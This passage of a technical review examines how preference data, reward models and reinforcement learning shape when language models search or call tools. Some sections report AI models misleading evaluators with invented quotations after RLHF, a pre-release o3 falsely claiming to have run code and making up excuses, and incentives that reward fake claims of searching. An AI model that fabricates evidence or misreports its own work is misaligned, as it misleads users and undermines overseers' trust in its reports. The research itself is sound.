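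The researchers also examined 52 cases that at least two of three AI judges got wrong. In 33, the judges focused on qualities that the criteria did not ask about. In four, they overlooked or tolerated missing or made-up references, often because precise numbers made the report look reliable. In another four, they took true facts to be made up because their own knowledge was incomplete or out of date. The count for references may be too low, because the judges that set the correct answers might have missed false references too.

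AI judges also did much worse when they scored each report separately. Qwen3-235B-Instruct was right on 81 percent of pairs when it compared the reports directly, but on only 52.5 percent when it scored them one at a time. The judges gave many reports the same score, most often 80 or 85. These ties matter for GRPO because a group of attempts with equal rewards provides no training signal.

### Training against a judge that cannot check

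A biased reward model does the most harm if the language model learns to exploit its mistakes. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. One version learned from a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another from one based on people's judgments of arguments. A third model, for programming, earned a reward if its code passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

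Human evaluators then judged whether each output was correct, without knowing if it came from before or after training. They had three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments. The table shows the changes. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
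|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate after training, but people approved of their outputs more often. On questions about a passage, the models invented supporting quotations both before and after training, and evaluators found the ones invented after training more convincing. In one case, a model defended a wrong answer about academic journals with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

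Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the passage experiment. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could not identify the correct answer. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could increase its reward mainly by sounding more convincing.

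Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52 percent to about 50. When they ran the new set-up with text missing, as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result may depend partly on the older model.

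The increases in the table are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary preference training does. The criticism also has limits because the researchers repeated only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the new outputs. They found milder faults in the programming experiment, where the system cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

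The faulty experiment may still be relevant to search, because reward models often score answers with citations without seeing the cited pages, just as this one scored arguments without seeing the passage. A reward model like this can learn what a supported claim usually looks like, but it cannot check a particular claim against its source. The corrected experiment suggests that access to the text helps, although the researchers gave the text to both models at once and did not measure how much each one needed it.

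### Claiming a check instead of making one

A model can also appear diligent by describing work it never did. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool to do so. In some conversations it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged an answer, it sometimes blamed a copying mistake instead of admitting that it had not run any code.

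Transluce suggested several possible causes but did not test them by training models. One was that rewards for correct answers give a model no reason to admit that it can't do something. Another was that o3 had learned to solve problems with a code tool and then acted as if it had the tool even when it didn't. A third was that the system discarded the model's earlier reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it no longer had that reasoning and made up an account. None of these explanations depends on human voters preferring answers that claim to have checked something.

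OpenAI says o3 uses tools while it reasons and was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the first two explanations but does not confirm them. The company has since withdrawn o3, so Transluce's findings do not show how often current models falsely claim to have used tools. OpenAI's test of GPT-5 with broken tools suggests that training can reduce the problem.

Under the KL-limited objective, a preference for visible checking could encourage false claims. Suppose a model searches on 50 percent of questions, answers plainly on 49 percent, and falsely claims to have searched on 1 percent. The reward model scores only the answer and adds a bonus of 0.2 for signs of a search, even if no search took place. If τ is 0.1, real searches rise to 87 percent and false claims to about 2 percent, because training multiplies both shares by the same factor before rescaling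 all three to total 100 percent.

If the developer also deducts 0.2 for each real search to save money, the deduction cancels the bonus for real searches but not for false claims. False claims then rise to 7 percent, or to 36 percent if τ is 0.05. Penalising calls can therefore encourage the model to pretend it made them, unless the reward also depends on the record of which calls it made. That record is easy to check automatically, but it can prove only that a search took place, not that the results support the answer.

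### Whether votes change the decision to search

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts compare 5,651 pairs of research reports. They used most of these comparisons to train a model that writes a rubric, or list of weighted criteria, for each question. The model earned a reward when an AI judge using its rubric gave a higher score to the report the experts preferred. They then used the model's rubrics to reward research agents during training.

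The best rubric writer picked the human favourite, decided by a majority vote of at least three experts, in 65.7 percent of new pairs. The share of unanimous votes implies that a single expert would have matched the majority about 86 percent of the time, counting that expert's own vote. The rubrics therefore seem to miss a fair amount of what the experts valued. Lv and colleagues describe 65.7 percent as close to the practical limit, but they base this on how often any two experts agreed with each other, which was 71.4 percent of the time.

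Training with the rubrics raised one agent's score on a standard test of research reports from 41.8 to 49.3. After training, the agents made between 6 and 39 tool calls per report, depending on the underlying model and how its work was organised. Lv and colleagues do not give the number of calls before training, so it is unclear whether the votes made the agents search more. Because every task called for research, a change in the number of searches would also not show whether an agent could recognise a question that needed no search.

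Sparrow provides older and more direct evidence that human preferences can change whether a model searches. Fine-tuning it on the replies that raters preferred made it search more often when raters wanted evidence. However, that test did not show whether raters preferred replies because they looked researched.

Training a model on human votes could lead it to make more unnecessary searches, because voters like visible sources. This is a reasonable inference from voters' preferences, the biases of reward models and the mathematics of training, but no published experiment appears to have tested it directly. The model might instead learn to cite the same search results more often, invent sources or write longer answers.

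### Making reward models less superficial

Researchers can train a reward model not to reward a superficial trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs of responses that both lacked the trait, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the training made them favour these traits too little.

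Developers could use the same method for citations by adding irrelevant links to rejected answers. But if they added links of every kind, the reward model might learn to penalise useful sources too.

A cheaper method changes only the reward model's final layer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, estimate a direction $C$ in the model's hidden states that tracks a trait such as length or confidence. If $w$ is the list of weights that turns the hidden state into a score, the new weights are

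$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

Here λ sets the strength of the edit, not the cost of a call. At λ = 1, the score no longer depends on that direction at all. The researchers choose the largest useful edit that lowers accuracy on ordinary preference data by at most a fixed amount.

Across five reward models, combining several of these edits raised average accuracy on one difficult test from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. On a set of human votes chosen because style was likely to mislead the reward model, accuracy rose from about 33 to 51 percent, which is still no better than guessing. Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two small assistants with an edited reward model. The assistants became less wordy and less flattering, and an AI judge rated their overall quality as similar. This is evidence that fixing a reward model can change the behaviour of assistants trained with it,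 but the evaluation did not cover the decision to search.

### Checking sources and scoring support separately

Removing a reward model's bias toward citations does not enable it to distinguish good citations from bad ones. Hou and colleagues propose giving AI judges tools to open the cited documents, but they did not test this. A judge with these tools should detect links to the wrong papers, and it could look up recent facts instead of judging them to be made up. These checks would also make training slower and more expensive, since a model may write many answers to each training question and the judge would have to check them all.

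Some developers have raters judge support separately from the rest of the answer, as GopherCite's did. Separate judgments prevent a pleasant style from hiding a bad source, but the effect on training depends on how developers combine them. Lv and colleagues score a report by multiplying its rating $v_k$ on each criterion, from 0 to 1, by a weight $w_k$:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

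Positive criteria have weights from 1 to 5, and errors have weights of −1 or −2. Suppose a rubric has ten positive criteria with an average weight of 3, and one error, unsupported sources, with a weight of −2. The weights add up to 28, so the error lowers a report's score by at most 2/28, or about 0.07. Raising the report's rating on one criterion of weight 5 from 0.6 to 1 would offset the whole loss. A rule that gives no credit to any report with unsupported central claims would prevent this.

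Even a strict rule works only if the judge can detect the error. The AI judge in Lv and colleagues' system sees the question, the criterion and the report, but not the cited pages. It can therefore notice a missing citation, but usually can't tell whether an existing one is accurate.

### Telling people not to count citations

Lv and colleagues also tried to improve the votes themselves. In their instructions, they warned the 16 experts that more citations do not make a report better, and told them to check whether each citation was relevant and supported its claim. They gave similar warnings about length and formatting. The experts had to read both reports in full before choosing, with a suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair. The researchers reviewed any choice made in under three minutes and had someone judge that pair again.

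These precautions are sensible, but two long reports can contain far more citations than anyone could check in 15 minutes. The instructions also listed verifiable citations as a sign of usefulness, so experts may still have preferred the report that looked better sourced. Lv and colleagues did not measure whether the warning changed any votes. They could test this by having two groups judge the same reports, warning only one group, and comparing how much the number of citations influenced each.

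## Preference pairs built from outcomes

Votes on finished answers rarely show whether a search was necessary. Researchers can test this more directly by running a model with and without the tool, and then turn the results into preference pairs for DPO or a similar method.

### From two runs to one pair

For each training question, the model answers once from memory and once when required to search. A program or an AI judge marks both answers. The run with the better result becomes the chosen response, and the other becomes the rejected one. If both answers are correct, the run without a search wins because it used fewer resources.

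In *When Should LLMs Search?* (2026), Kim builds training labels this way and gives two examples. Asked what Lothrop Stoddard did for a living, the model answers incorrectly from memory, but a search shows that he was a writer and journalist. The label is therefore "search", and the run with the search becomes the chosen response. Asked for the capital of Georgia, the model without search asks whether the user means the country or the US state. With search, it settles on one meaning and answers too soon. The label is therefore "do not search", and the follow-up question becomes the chosen response.

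Sometimes neither run succeeds. Suppose a user asks for the score of yesterday's cup final. In one run, the model guesses wrongly from memory, and in the other it searches, finds a report on last year's final and gives that score. Kim labels such questions "unsolved". Neither response should be the chosen one, so a developer can leave the question out, or write a third response that admits the score could not be found and mark it as preferred to both wrong answers.

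| Answer from memory | Answer with search | Label | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Do not search | Answer from memory |
| Right | Wrong | Do not search | Answer from memory |
| Wrong | Right | Search | Answer with search |
| Wrong | Wrong | Unsolved | None, or an added response that abstains |

Training on a pair of full responses affects more than the decision to search, because the two responses also differ in wording, length and content. Developers who want to train only the decision can cut both responses off after the first action, so that one contains a search and the other contains the start of an answer.

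Kim used these labels to train two small models and scored the models with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 score combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of the questions belonging under that label that the model found. If 80 of 100 questions need no search, a model that never searches is right 80 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it finds none of the questions that need a search.

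Gemma E2B's macro-F1 rose from 0.7082 before training to 0.8235 afterwards, and Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 0.7053 to 0.8365. Supervised fine-tuning on the labels improved both models, and preference training improved them further. Gemma mainly learned to skip needless searches, while Qwen also missed fewer useful ones. Kim attributes the gains to better decisions on individual questions, not to a change in the overall search rate.

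These scores measure agreement with the labels, so a needless search counts as much as a missed search that leaves the user with a wrong answer. They also cover only questions that qualified for a label, which presumably excludes the unsolved ones. Kim traces the unsolved questions to several causes, including the model's limited ability, the retrieval limit and poor use of the evidence. A stronger model or a higher retrieval limit would therefore change some of the labels.

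### Luck and ties

A model's answers vary between attempts, so one run of each kind can produce a misleading label. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a correct answer from memory and $p_1$ the probability with search. If the runs are independent, a question gets the label "search" with probability $(1-p_0)\,p_1$. It gets "do not search" with probability $p_0$, because memory wins the ties. For a set of questions that the model cannot tell apart, DPO then has this optimum:

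$$\text{odds of searching after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{(1-p_0)\,p_1}{p_0}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Suppose the model is right 50 percent of the time from memory and 90 percent of the time with search. The fraction in brackets is then 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Because this is below 1, training makes the model less likely to search, even though searching would raise its accuracy by 40 percentage points. If τ is 0.1, a model that starts out searching half the time ends up searching 26 percent of the time.

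Training favours searching only if $p_1 - p_0$ is greater than $p_0\,p_1$, the probability that both runs are right. When accuracy with search is 90 percent, a search has to add at least 43 percentage points. The labels then have the same effect as subtracting 43 percent of the reward for a correct answer each time the model searches. The threshold is this high because DPO uses only which response won, not by how much. A pair in which both answers are right and skipping the search saves one cent counts as much as a pair in which searching corrects a wrong answer.

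Dropping the ties has the opposite effect, because training then favours searching whenever it improves accuracy at all. If a developer keeps a share $f$ of the ties, the gain in accuracy has to exceed $f\,p_0\,p_1$ for training to favour searching. With a tenth of the ties kept and 90 percent accuracy with search, the gain has to exceed about 7 percentage points. The more ties the developer keeps, the more a search has to improve accuracy, whether or not the developer intended this.

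The distortion matters most on questions that the model sometimes gets right from memory, and it disappears on those it always or never gets right. Chen (2026), in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, studied systems that choose which of several open models should answer, and found that noise from single runs accounted for 12 to 36 percent of the apparent gap between existing systems and a perfect chooser. Deciding whether to search is a different choice, but single runs can mislead there too.

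### Estimating what the model knows

Repeated attempts give a steadier estimate of $p_0$. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, had two models answer each training question several times without tools. They estimated each model's knowledge either by how much its answers agreed or by how often they were correct.

The researchers ranked four outcomes from best to worst: a correct answer without a tool, a correct answer with one, a wrong answer without one, and a wrong answer with one. However, they trained the models with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. If the estimate for a question fell below a threshold, the training example contained a tool call. Otherwise, it contained a direct answer. This teaches the model to call the tool even when the tool can't help, although the ranking places a wrong answer without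 a call above a wrong answer with one.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with retrieved text as the tool. The last column subtracts 0.4 points for each percentage point of questions on which the model searched.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of questions searched | Accuracy minus search penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 62.5% | 0% | 62.5 |
| Always search | 95.8% | 100% | 55.8 |
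| Untrained model decides | 89.5% | 78.0% | 58.3 |
| Agreement among samples, no training | 87.3% | 45.7% | 69.0 |
| Trained on agreement labels | 77.0% | 25.1% | 67.0 |
| Trained on correctness labels | 91.1% | 42.3% | 74.2 |

Training on correctness labels nearly halved the number of searches and slightly raised accuracy compared with letting the untrained model decide. It also made the decision to call a tool better calibrated. The trained model used tools less when its accuracy without them was higher, while the untrained model used them at almost the same rate regardless. Agreement labels were less useful, probably because the model sometimes repeated the same mistake.

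The penalty in this test is high, implying that a correct answer is worth only 2.5 cents if a search costs one cent. The retrieval was also unusually helpful, raising accuracy by 33 points. In the tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, retrieving for every question made the same Llama model slightly less accurate on TriviaQA. When a tool nearly always works, a model that needs help will usually benefit from calling it, so labels based only on what the model knows work well. With weaker retrieval, the same labels would teach the model to search on many questions where searching doesn't help.

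The mix of training examples also affected how often the models called tools. On TriviaQA, the total number of needless and missed calls was lowest when 30 percent of the examples used the tool. Another version of the training doesn't fix this balance in advance. It teaches the model to write a confidence score beside its answer, and the system calls the tool when that score falls below a threshold the developer chooses. On TriviaQA, this version searched on 29.7 percent of questions and got 82.9 percent right, for a score of 71.0 after the penalty. If the price of a search changes, the developer can move the threshold without retraining the model, but the model has to write an answer before the system can decide whether to search.

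### Training a model to make fewer calls

Zeng and colleagues used DPO to discourage needless calls to a Python interpreter. They sampled 1,024 responses from each model to each of the 7,500 problems in GSM8K's training set, or about 7.7 million responses per model. They then paired responses to the same problem, preferring correct ones with few calls, usually none or one, over responses with many. They trained for a single pass through the pairs, with τ set to 0.05.

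ReTool-32B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning to use the interpreter, made an average of 2.56 fewer calls per problem, a drop of 82.8 percent. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, made 0.52 fewer, a drop of 22.7 percent. The table gives the results on each test, with calls per problem in brackets.

| Model | Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool-32B | GSM8K | 87.3% (2.5) | 94.2% (0.5) |
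| ReTool-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% (3.1) | 53.3% (1.2) |
| ReTool-32B | AIME 2025 | 36.7% (3.1) | 43.3% (2.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 86.1% (2.2) | 89.6% (1.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 43.3% (1.9) | 33.3% (1.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 26.7% (1.2) | 33.3% (1.5) |

ReTool-32B cut its calls by 80 percent on the easy GSM8K problems but by only about 20 percent on AIME 2025. This suggests that it learned to be somewhat selective, though the GSM8K problems are also the most similar to its training data. Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on AIME 2024 and gained almost 7 on AIME 2025. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to three and two problems, and either could be due to chance.

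The gains on GSM8K look less impressive when compared with the models' results without an interpreter. In the same paper's eight-attempt test, ReTool-32B solved about 95 percent of GSM8K without a tool, and Qwen3-8B solved about 96 percent. Giving the models an interpreter lowered their scores, and preference training recovered most of that loss for ReTool-32B but only part of it for Qwen3-8B. The experiment shows that preference pairs can teach a model to make fewer calls, but on GSM8K a developer could have done as well by removing the tool.

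The preferred response in these pairs also never makes more calls than the rejected one, even though Zeng and colleagues had found that Qwen3-8B often made no calls on the problems it was worst at. The DPO loss on such pairs keeps falling as responses with many calls become rarer, so only the length of training limits the effect. Longer training, or training on problems where calls help more, could easily lead the model to make too few calls. Adding pairs in which extra calls turn a wrong answer into a right one would reward the model for making useful calls.

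### Choosing among four kinds of response

A model also needs to know what to do when none of its tools fits the request. Ross and colleagues built the When2Call preference pairs from rewritten questions to teach this. In each pair, the right type of response, such as a follow-up question, is preferred to a wrong one, so there is no need to run the model both with and without a tool call.

The researchers trained three versions of Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B. The first learned from existing tool-calling examples. The second also learned from When2Call examples through supervised fine-tuning. The third learned from the existing examples and was then trained on When2Call preference pairs with reward-aware preference optimization, a method related to DPO that also accounts for how much better the chosen response is.

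| Measure | Existing examples | When2Call fine-tuning | When2Call preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 for the type of response | 31.9 | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| Chose a tool call when no tool was available | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Made no call when the tools were irrelevant | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |
| Tool-calling accuracy | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |

The last two rows come from a separate test, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Fine-tuning made the model better at avoiding unnecessary tool calls but less accurate when it should have called a tool. Preference training improved avoidance even more without that loss of accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter version, however, lost accuracy with both methods, falling from 57.9 percent to 51.7 after fine-tuning and to 54.0 after preference training.

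The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because Ross and colleagues also designed the preference data to improve tool calls. They added pairs that ranked a correct call above one with a missing argument, a wrong value or a missing step. They also increased the share of questions that needed a call, to stop the model from becoming too cautious. These changes may explain much of the recovery in tool-calling accuracy.

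Macro-F1 may also understate the improvement. It depends on which of four prewritten responses the model assigned the highest probability, so a model can lose points for favoring different wording. When the 8B model wrote its own responses and GPT-4 Turbo classified them, its macro-F1 was 66.1 after preference training, compared with 57.1 after fine-tuning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.6 on the same 300 questions, though the 8B model had the advantage of training on similar questions.

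When2Call keeps only questions that require a tool, such as those about live information or a private database, so a direct answer is always wrong and can appear in the training pairs only as a rejected response. It therefore does not test whether a model refrains from searching for facts it knows. The researchers also removed arithmetic questions, where a model might manage alone but do better with a calculator. Without other training data in which direct answers are correct, a model could learn to avoid answering from memory whenever its prompt lists a tool.

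### Decisions within a longer search

An agent that can search repeatedly has to decide after each result whether to search again. If the whole attempt receives one label, a useful first search and a needless fourth one get the same credit or blame. In *To Search or Not to Search*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) label each step separately.

The researchers went back to each point where the agent had searched and had it answer with the information it had so far. If that answer was correct, they counted the search as unnecessary and preferred the early answer to the search. If the agent's final answer was wrong, they had it continue searching and preferred the longer attempt. They made 20,000 training examples this way and used DPO to train two agents that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

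The table shows results for the smaller agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, on Natural Questions.

| Preference pairs used | Accuracy | Searches per question | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 2.01 | 32.8% | 52.1% |
| Both kinds | 39.4% | 1.90 | 30.8% | 51.8% |
| Only pairs against over-searching | 39.2% | 1.76 | 28.8% | 53.6% |
| Only pairs against under-searching | 38.7% | 2.22 | 35.8% | 44.1% |

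Using both kinds of pair slightly improved all four measures. Using only pairs that favoured stopping raised the under-search rate 1.3 to 1.7 points above its starting value across two agents and three question sets. This is to be expected, since those pairs always reward fewer searches.

The figures for training on one kind of pair are doubtful, however, because they match more closely than separate measurements normally would. When the training pairs only discouraged under-searching, the over-search rate rose by exactly 3.0 points and running time by exactly 15 percent in all six combinations of agent and question set. When they only discouraged over-searching, accuracy was exactly 0.2 points below the full method in all six.

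The labels also have problems. Zhang and colleagues treat every wrong final answer as under-searching, but an agent can also misread a page or fail to find anything however long it searches. Their over-search labels may be unreliable too. When they separately checked searches they had labelled unnecessary, the agent answered correctly only 23.6 percent of the time without searching. Some of the early answers behind those labels may have been lucky guesses, unless the check also removed results from earlier searches.

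*Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) changes the rule according to how hard a question is for the current model. Its method, Tool-Light, trains an agent that has a search tool and a code interpreter. In the first round of DPO, the chosen response is generally a correct attempt with few tool calls, and the rejected one is a wrong attempt with more.

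The partly trained model then attempts the questions again. If at least half its attempts are correct, the question counts as easy, and the pairs continue to favour fewer calls. If the number of correct attempts is less than half the number of wrong ones, the question counts as hard, and the researchers choose the correct attempt with the longest reasoning and reject the wrong attempt with the shortest. This discourages the model from stopping too early, although longer reasoning doesn't necessarily involve more calls.

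Tool-Light scored an average of 58.0 on ten sets of mathematical and factual questions, compared with 56.6 for Tool-Star, a similar agent. When the researchers picked the chosen responses at random, Tool-Light's score fell to 53.6, and the model did worse on their measure of whether it makes the calls it needs. But in most of Tool-Light's pairs, the chosen response is correct and the rejected one is wrong, so the model may have improved mainly by learning from correct answers. The results don't show how much it gained from the preference about calls.

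Tool-Light also doesn't teach a model when not to use tools. Chen and colleagues kept only training questions that their starting model had answered wrongly without tools. The model can learn from these questions how many calls to make, but few of them are cases where no call is needed.

A correct early answer may still be a guess, so *BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence for it. In a successful search, a stronger teacher model looks for the first point where the agent gave a correct answer supported by the evidence it had collected. That answer becomes the chosen response, and a plausible but unnecessary further search becomes the rejected one. In a failed search, the teacher looks for specific mistakes, such as following the wrong person or dropping a condition from the question, and writes a correction.

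The teacher judges each step without access to the results of the agent's next search, so a sensible search isn't penalised just because it finds nothing. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, an agent trained this way scored 4.8 points higher than one trained to imitate whole searches. But the method depends on the teacher's judgment, and a teacher that mistakes weak evidence for support would train the agent to stop searching too soon.

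### Stale labels

Each label reflects the model, the search tool and the time of the test. If a developer uses a small model's pairs to train a larger one, many "search" labels will be attached to questions the larger model can answer without searching. Pairs from a large model would train a small one to answer without searching even when it can't answer correctly. Changing the search engine can also change the labels, because the "search" label depends on what the search finds.

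Preference pairs can also go out of date. If a model correctly names a company's chief executive when researchers build the pairs, the question is labelled "do not search". After the executive resigns, training on that pair teaches the model to give an outdated answer without checking. Developers could avoid this by labelling questions about current jobs, prices and records "search", even when the model can answer them correctly from memory.

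Training makes labels stale because it changes the model that produced them, so Chen and colleagues collected new attempts after each round. The average score was 57.9 after one round of resampling and 58.0 after two, but fell to 54.1 after five. They suggest that fewer useful pairs remained in later rounds and that the model began to overfit. New labels can't make up for a shrinking supply of informative questions, so later rounds probably need new questions too.

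### When the user wants a source

A correct answer may leave out something else the user asked for. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug and a link to the official guidance. If the model gives the right dose both with and without searching, a rule that checks only the number labels the question "do not search". Training on the resulting pair would teach the model to skip the search, even though the nurse asked for a link.

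If the nurse explicitly asks for a source, the rule can mark any answer without a real one as a failure. The case is harder when the nurse doesn't mention a source but would still want to check the dose. Running the model with and without search doesn't help here, because it shows only whether the search changed the answer. Developers would have to ask users how much they value being able to check the answer, and their votes could again reward irrelevant links as well as useful ones.

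## Reinforcement learning that rewards answers and charges for calls

Preference pairs label one response as better in advance, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts with a working tool. Many later studies compare their methods with Search-R1, a 2025 search agent with about the simplest reward possible. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, describe this reward as outcome-only. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of how many searches the model made.

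### Credit for every search in a correct attempt

Suppose a model attempts a question four times. It answers from memory in attempts A and D, searches once in B, and searches three times in C, although the first search in C found the answer. Only D is wrong. The table shows each attempt's GRPO advantage under the outcome-only reward, and after subtracting 0.05 from that reward for each search.

| Attempt | Searches | Answer | Outcome-only reward | Advantage | Reward with charge | Advantage |
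|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Right | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| B | 1 | Right | 1 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| C | 3 | Right | 1 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0.00 | −1.72 |

Under the outcome-only reward, training reinforces C's two needless searches as much as the one that found the answer. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to GRPO assigning a single advantage to a whole attempt. Training on this group also favours searching in general, because the two attempts that began with a search have a combined advantage of 1.15, compared with −1.15 for the two that didn't, even though one of those was right.

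The penalty ranks the correct attempts sensibly, but C's advantage is still positive, so training still reinforces its needless searches. The advantage would become negative only if the penalty were above 0.125 per search.

Search agents trained on outcomes alone learn to search by default. When Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one this way in *SAAS*, almost every attempt included a search by the 50th training step. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising, to about half. Outcome rewards also made a Search-R1 model with 7 billion parameters search a lot without making it good at choosing when. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the trained model in *Search Wisely* on questions that need several steps. It could have answered correctly without searching at 27.7 percent of the steps where it searched, yet it was wrong at 34 percent of the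 steps where it didn't.

Training can reward searches that could not have found the evidence. Zhao, Ding and colleagues checked 9,000 training questions against the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these studies search, and found that supporting documents were missing for 3,321 of them. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once. It answered 831 correctly on every attempt, so the advantages were zero. For the other 866, only some attempts were correct, and any search in a correct attempt gained credit, although the answer may well have come from memory. Adding the missing documents raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the difference between the training methods they compared.

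Zhao and colleagues tested three methods that give each search its own credit, but an outcome-only reward had the highest average accuracy in three of five settings. One of the three methods, IGPO, rewards a search for raising the model's probability of the correct answer. With Qwen3-8B, IGPO used more searches than the outcome-only reward (an average of 2.99 per question versus 1.72) and had similar average accuracy (49.1 percent versus 49.5 percent).

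Ma and colleagues use the model as its own teacher. After a group of attempts, they show the model all the queries and which attempts succeeded, then train it to move its original query wording towards what it would write with that information. This raised accuracy, but the extra training applies only to the words inside a query, not to the marker that opens a search, so only the ordinary reward trains the decision whether to search.

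### The effect of a small charge on a maths model

Zeng and colleagues, who also used a Python interpreter as the tool, tracked the number of calls during training and then added a penalty for calls. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on outcomes alone, its calls per problem on two AIME competitions rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

They consider most of this rise excessive because it passed a ceiling they had estimated from 1,024 attempts per problem by the model before reinforcement learning. But that model could solve fewer of the hard problems, and the estimate couldn't cover the calls needed for problems it never solved, so some of the extra calls may have been useful. By the end of outcome-only training, accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 10 percent in the original Qwen model to 40 percent, though an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning contributed to that gain.

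The researchers then continued training with a new reward. A wrong answer earned −1, and a correct one earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call, so a correct answer that used the maximum of 16 calls still earned 0.2. The table shows accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets.

| Model | Test | Outcome-only reward | With charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GSM8K | 92.3% (2.2) | 92.4% (0.3) |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 40.0% (4.5) | 35.8% (2.3) |
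| 7B | AIME 2025 | 23.3% (8.6) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B | GSM8K | 94.1% (0.5) | 94.9% (0.1) |
| 32B | AIME 2024 | 56.9% (3.2) | 59.2% (1.5) |
| 32B | AIME 2025 | 54.7% (4.1) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The 7B model's average number of calls across the three tests fell by 66.7 percent, from 5.1 to 1.7. Zeng and colleagues report a 60.7 percent cut for the 32B model, from 2.8 to 1.1, but the figures in the table average 2.6 before the penalty, so the cut is about 58 percent. The 7B model's score on AIME 2024 fell by 4.2 points. It attempted each of the 30 problems eight times, so it got ten fewer attempts right out of 240, which could be due to chance.

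The size of the cut is less certain than it appears from these figures. In the paper's tests of different group sizes and sampling temperatures for the new reward, the 7B models average between 4.7 and 5.1 calls, hardly fewer than without a penalty for calls. Unless those runs left out the penalty, the result depends heavily on the set-up.

Like the other interpreter results, this one may not carry over to search, where reasoning can't replace a missing fact.

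### How a charge can teach a model never to search

When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on searches, accuracy stayed below that of outcome-only training, the number of searches dropped sharply, and training collapsed at around step 250.

GRPO's reward scaling helps explain how this can happen. Suppose all four attempts at a hard question are wrong, and two of them searched once. Without a penalty for searching, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the rewards are −0.05, −0.05, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. A penalty of 0.001 would give the same advantages.

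Suppose that on this question the model is never right from memory and is right 5 percent of the time when it searches. About 90 percent of such groups contain only wrong answers, and each of them discourages searching at full strength. The remaining groups favour searching, but there are too few of them to offset this. Training therefore discourages the search, even though it is clearly worth making by the cost-benefit rule, since it adds 5 points of accuracy for a penalty of a thousandth of the reward for a correct answer.

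Penalizing calls only in correct attempts removes this problem, because a group of wrong answers then has equal rewards again. Zeng and colleagues did this, which may be why their model kept making calls on hard problems.

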